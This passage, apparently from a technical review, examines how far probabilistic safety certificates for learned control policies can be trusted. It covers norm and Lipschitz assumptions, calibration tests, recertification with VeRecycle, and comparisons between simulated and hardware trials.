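Longer variational training gave both more accurate predictions and stronger certificates, but a less accurate model does not necessarily give a weaker certificate. For example, a model that uses a friction of 2 instead of the true value of 1 predicts that a puck at speed 0.5 stops after 1.25 units, when it actually glides for 2.5. If an obstacle is 2 units away, this error would strengthen the certificate of a policy that does not brake.

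The certified probability rose both when longer training made the model more accurate and when a different inference method made its predictions more confident, so a high value alone doesn't show that the model is good.

### Runs of the model or runs of the puck

Comparing a certificate with success rates under the true dynamics is one way to see whether it carries over. The published rates may not allow this comparison, because the 2023 article is inconsistent about whether its simulated runs used the BNN or the real environment.

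The appendix's equations for the true puck contain no noise, and the policies are deterministic. From one starting state, the true puck would therefore follow the same path all 500 times, and the success rate would be 0 or 1. Rates such as 0.789 and 0.94 must come from the BNN, from varied starting states, or from noise that the appendix leaves out. The caption for the learned policies mentions a single initial state, so the BNN is the more likely source.

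If the runs did not use the true equations, the gap between 0.94 and the certified probability measures only how conservative the proof is. The perfect score under variational inference might then occur because weights sampled from the posterior usually give similar predictions. If the runs did use the true equations, they show that the policies work on one simulated system with simple linear dynamics.

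### A limit on the norm

Other methods replace the posterior with assumptions about the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues note that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics. Without them, the dynamics could do anything between the observed states.

For GPs, the main assumption is that the norm of the unknown function is at most a known number B. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when B is wrong. Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a setting, such as a controller's gain, by trial and error, and tries only values that a GP error bound shows to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on an artificial function with norm 10 and allowed a failure probability of 1 per cent. No run tried an unsafe value when B was the true norm, but 1,338 runs did when B was 2.5. When they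 set the factor β in the error bound to 2 instead of calculating it, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for their pendulum, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe value.

In a separate test on 100 random functions, the band with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function for 27 per cent of data sets on average. The rate varied greatly between functions, so the failure rate on one system is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

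Setting B very high does not solve the problem either, because the error bounds become so wide that the method cannot certify any new value and stops exploring. It is also hard to say what counts as high, because the norm has no direct physical meaning. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical limit from realistic knowledge in non-trivial cases. Reed and colleagues, by contrast, write that an earlier technique can formally bound B. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still describes finding a reliable limit that is not too conservative as an open problem. It mentions the workaround of computing the norm of the learned function and multiplying it by a safety factor.

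Observations can show that the norm limit B is too small, but they cannot confirm that it is large enough. Of all the functions that pass through a set of noise-free observations, one has the smallest norm, which is easy to compute. The true function's norm is at least this large, so if the computed value exceeds B, then B is too small. If it does not, the true function may still have a sharp bend between the observations that raises its norm above B.

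In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) estimate the norm by extrapolation. They compute the smallest norm of any function that fits the data, on finer and finer grids of observations. This value rises towards the true norm, and for sufficiently smooth functions the remaining gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing. They can therefore estimate the limit by fitting a curve to the values. A second version slightly overestimates the limit to give an upper bound.

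On test functions with known norms, the second version was accurate to within 0.6 per cent. Wenzel and colleagues write that it always gave an upper bound, but their table contains one exception, an estimate of 4.49873 for a norm of 4.49880. A small safety factor would cover the difference. They acknowledge that the method is partly heuristic, because the theory describes the limit of ever finer grids and any real grid is finite.

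The method would not yet help with the puck. It needs noise-free observations on a dense grid, safe access to every grid point and a function with few inputs, and it does not cover the usual GP kernel. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead overestimate the norm from data during safe Bayesian optimisation and prove a safety guarantee for the result.

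### Lipschitz constants, noise and priors

Fiedler and colleagues propose dropping the norm from the safety check altogether. Their alternative requires only a limit L on how quickly the function can change and a limit E on the noise. After measuring a safety score y at one setting, the method treats another setting at distance d as safe if

y − E − L·d ≥ the required score

With a measured score of y = 1, a measurement error of at most E = 0.1, and a score that changes by at most L = 2 per unit change in the setting, every setting within 0.2 of the measured one meets a required score of 0.5 and is therefore safe. This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process (GP) only affects which safe setting is tried next, so a poor GP can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

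A Lipschitz constant L is easier to judge than a norm, because an engineer may know how sensitive a machine is to its settings. But as with the norm, data can show that an assumed limit is too low and can't confirm that it is high enough. If two noise-free transitions start 0.1 apart and end 0.15 apart, L is at least 1.5, but other transitions may require a larger value. In the IMDPs of Nazeri and colleagues, setting L too low makes the boxes of possible next states too small, so the certified probability may be too high. They describe estimating L either by sampling models from a prior distribution over the dynamics and computing a confidence interval, or from observations alone, which requires additional smoothness assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues add that estimating L requires trying settings that must already be safe.

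The noise assumption is easier to test, because the differences between predicted and observed next states show the noise directly wherever the model is accurate. Recent error bounds also make weaker assumptions about the noise. Reed and colleagues assume only that its size is bounded, and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) derives bounds that do not assume it is Gaussian.

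The prior is hardest to test in regions without data, where the model's stated uncertainty comes from the prior alone. If a corner of the table has no data, collecting the transitions needed to check the prior there may be unsafe. Errors in the posterior are easier to find in the middle of the table, where new transitions can reveal them.

### Fresh trials

Running the finished policy on the real system tests all the assumptions together. If all 500 runs succeed, the limit of about 0.6 per cent on the failure rate applies to the real puck, whatever its dynamics and noise. The runs have to be new, because only a weaker bound, such as Pick-to-Learn's, holds for a policy tuned on the same runs. At 95 per cent confidence, showing a success probability of at least 0.9 takes 29 successes in a row, 0.99 takes 299, and 0.999 takes 2,995.

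Trials can also cast doubt on a certificate. If the success probability is at least 0.9, the chance of ten or more failures in 50 runs is at most 2.5 per cent. A posterior-average guarantee, however, can hold even if the policy always fails on the real puck, because an average of 0.9 allows the policy to fail every time in models that make up a tenth of the posterior. Trials show whether the real puck behaves like those models.

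The evidence is weaker for untried starting states. Even if the 500 starting states are random, the 0.6 per cent is an average over their distribution, so the policy could still fail every time from a small region containing 0.5 per cent of the starts.

Simulated trials do not test the real system. *CORE-RL* (2026) bases its certificates on 10,000 simulated episodes for each policy at each of 12 disturbance levels, and compares an upper limit on the failure rate with a threshold of 5 per cent. If no episodes failed, the limit at each level would be about 0.055 per cent with an overall confidence of 95 per cent, but it would apply only to the simulator. According to *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), adding zero-mean noise during training makes a policy more robust, but a systematic bias can still invalidate the guarantee on the physical robot.

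### Testing predictions over several steps

A *calibration test* checks the model's uncertainty rather than the policy. The tester keeps some real runs out of the training data, uses the model to predict the distribution of the state after, say, ten steps, and counts how often the actual state falls inside the predicted 90 per cent region. If the model is well calibrated, about 180 of 200 independent cases should fall inside, and counts between 172 and 188 would be within normal chance variation.

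The test has to cover as many steps as the certificate relies on. Redrawing a fixed quantity at every step causes an error that appears only from the second step on, so a one-step test would miss it.

Repeated runs on one table are not independent tests of epistemic uncertainty, because they all share the same friction. If most of the predicted spread comes from not knowing the friction, the 90 per cent region may contain nearly all the runs or nearly none, even if the posterior was reasonable. Runs from different parts of the table help when the errors there have different causes. Regions that no run visited remain unchecked even if the model passes the test.

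Ma and colleagues compute their error margins with conformal prediction, which turns such comparisons into a guarantee for new runs from the same distribution. A poor model widens the margin but does not invalidate it. Scampicchio and colleagues note that the method is fast but does not use the information in the posterior. A finite margin requires at least 99 runs at probability 0.99 and at least 999 at 0.999.

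The guarantee holds on average over starting states, so the margin could fail for every run that starts behind the obstacle if such runs are rare. A new policy visits different states, so it generally needs new calibration runs.

### Recovering a certificate after a change

Conditions may change after certification, for instance when someone spills water on part of a warehouse floor. Certifying the policy again can take a long time. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how much of the old guarantee still holds if the dynamics have changed only in a known region, even when the change itself is unknown.

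Their method starts from a reach-avoid certificate V like that of Žikelić and colleagues, which is at most 1 at the start and guarantees success with probability p. Let m be the lowest value of V in the changed region. If m is at least 1, the new guaranteed probability is

min( p, 1 − 1/m )

The proof counts entering the changed region as a failure. Outside the region, the dynamics are unchanged, so V still falls on average, and the probability that it ever climbs from 1 to m is at most 1/m. With p = 0.9, the guarantee drops to 0.8 if m = 5 but stays at 0.9 if m = 20, because the system was already unlikely to enter the region. If the region contains a starting state, the proof gives no useful guarantee.

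Lutz and colleagues also prove that the same V cannot support a higher guarantee for every possible change. For example, the system might get stuck in the region, and V would then never fall there.

The VeRecycle experiments used a simulated robot that moves between nine rooms, with unknown dynamics in one of them. In one example, the guarantee for moving between two neighbouring rooms fell from 0.88 to 0.70. Certifying from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, and VeRecycle was about a thousand times faster. VeRecycle also gave better guarantees. For certificates that were low only in the start and goal rooms, its guarantees averaged 0.65, compared with 0.53 for certifying from scratch.

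For longer routes, the robot uses a separate certified policy for each pair of rooms, and the route's guarantee is the product of the policies' guarantees. When a room on the original route changed, that route's guarantee dropped to zero. A detour using policies with guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62 still had an overall guarantee of about 0.34 without any retraining.

VeRecycle depends on knowing where the change is. If the whole floor becomes slightly more slippery, the changed region includes the start and the old certificate no longer holds. The original certificate must also be correct for the unchanged part of the floor, because VeRecycle does not correct errors in the original model.

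### Tests on hardware

Wicker, Nazeri and Lutz and their colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. The clearest comparison between a formal guarantee and real failures is in *Case Study* (Ivanov and colleagues, 2019), which used a small racing car that steers using laser distance measurements. Ivanov and colleagues trained several neural network controllers in simulation, verified that they were safe there, and then ran them on a real car.

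The proof ruled out crashes, but the real car drove safely about 90 per cent of the time with all reflective surfaces covered. Faulty laser measurements caused the crashes, and there were more when the surfaces were uncovered. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that metallic surfaces deflect the laser beams, so the car's measurements show gaps where there are walls. The failures therefore came from the proof's assumption about sensing. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the unsafe behaviour by adding similar faults to the simulation, but they could not train a controller that coped with the faults.

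Learning from the real machine reduces dependence on a simulator. In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) recorded a humanoid robot walking under its existing controller and learned a probabilistic model of how its motion differed from a simpler model's predictions. A safety layer uses this learned model to adjust the robot's commands and limit the probability of a collision. The robot avoided obstacles in various indoor and outdoor settings.

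Other hardware tests give little information about small failure probabilities. *FAITH* (2026) demonstrates obstacle avoidance on a humanoid robot, but only qualitatively, and the learned controller has no formal guarantee. *ORN-CBF* (2025) tests learned safety filters, which correct unsafe actions, on a ground robot with ten random obstacle layouts per method. Two versions of the filter succeeded in all ten runs, while the other methods succeeded in two, four and seven. Even with ten successes in ten runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 26 per cent.
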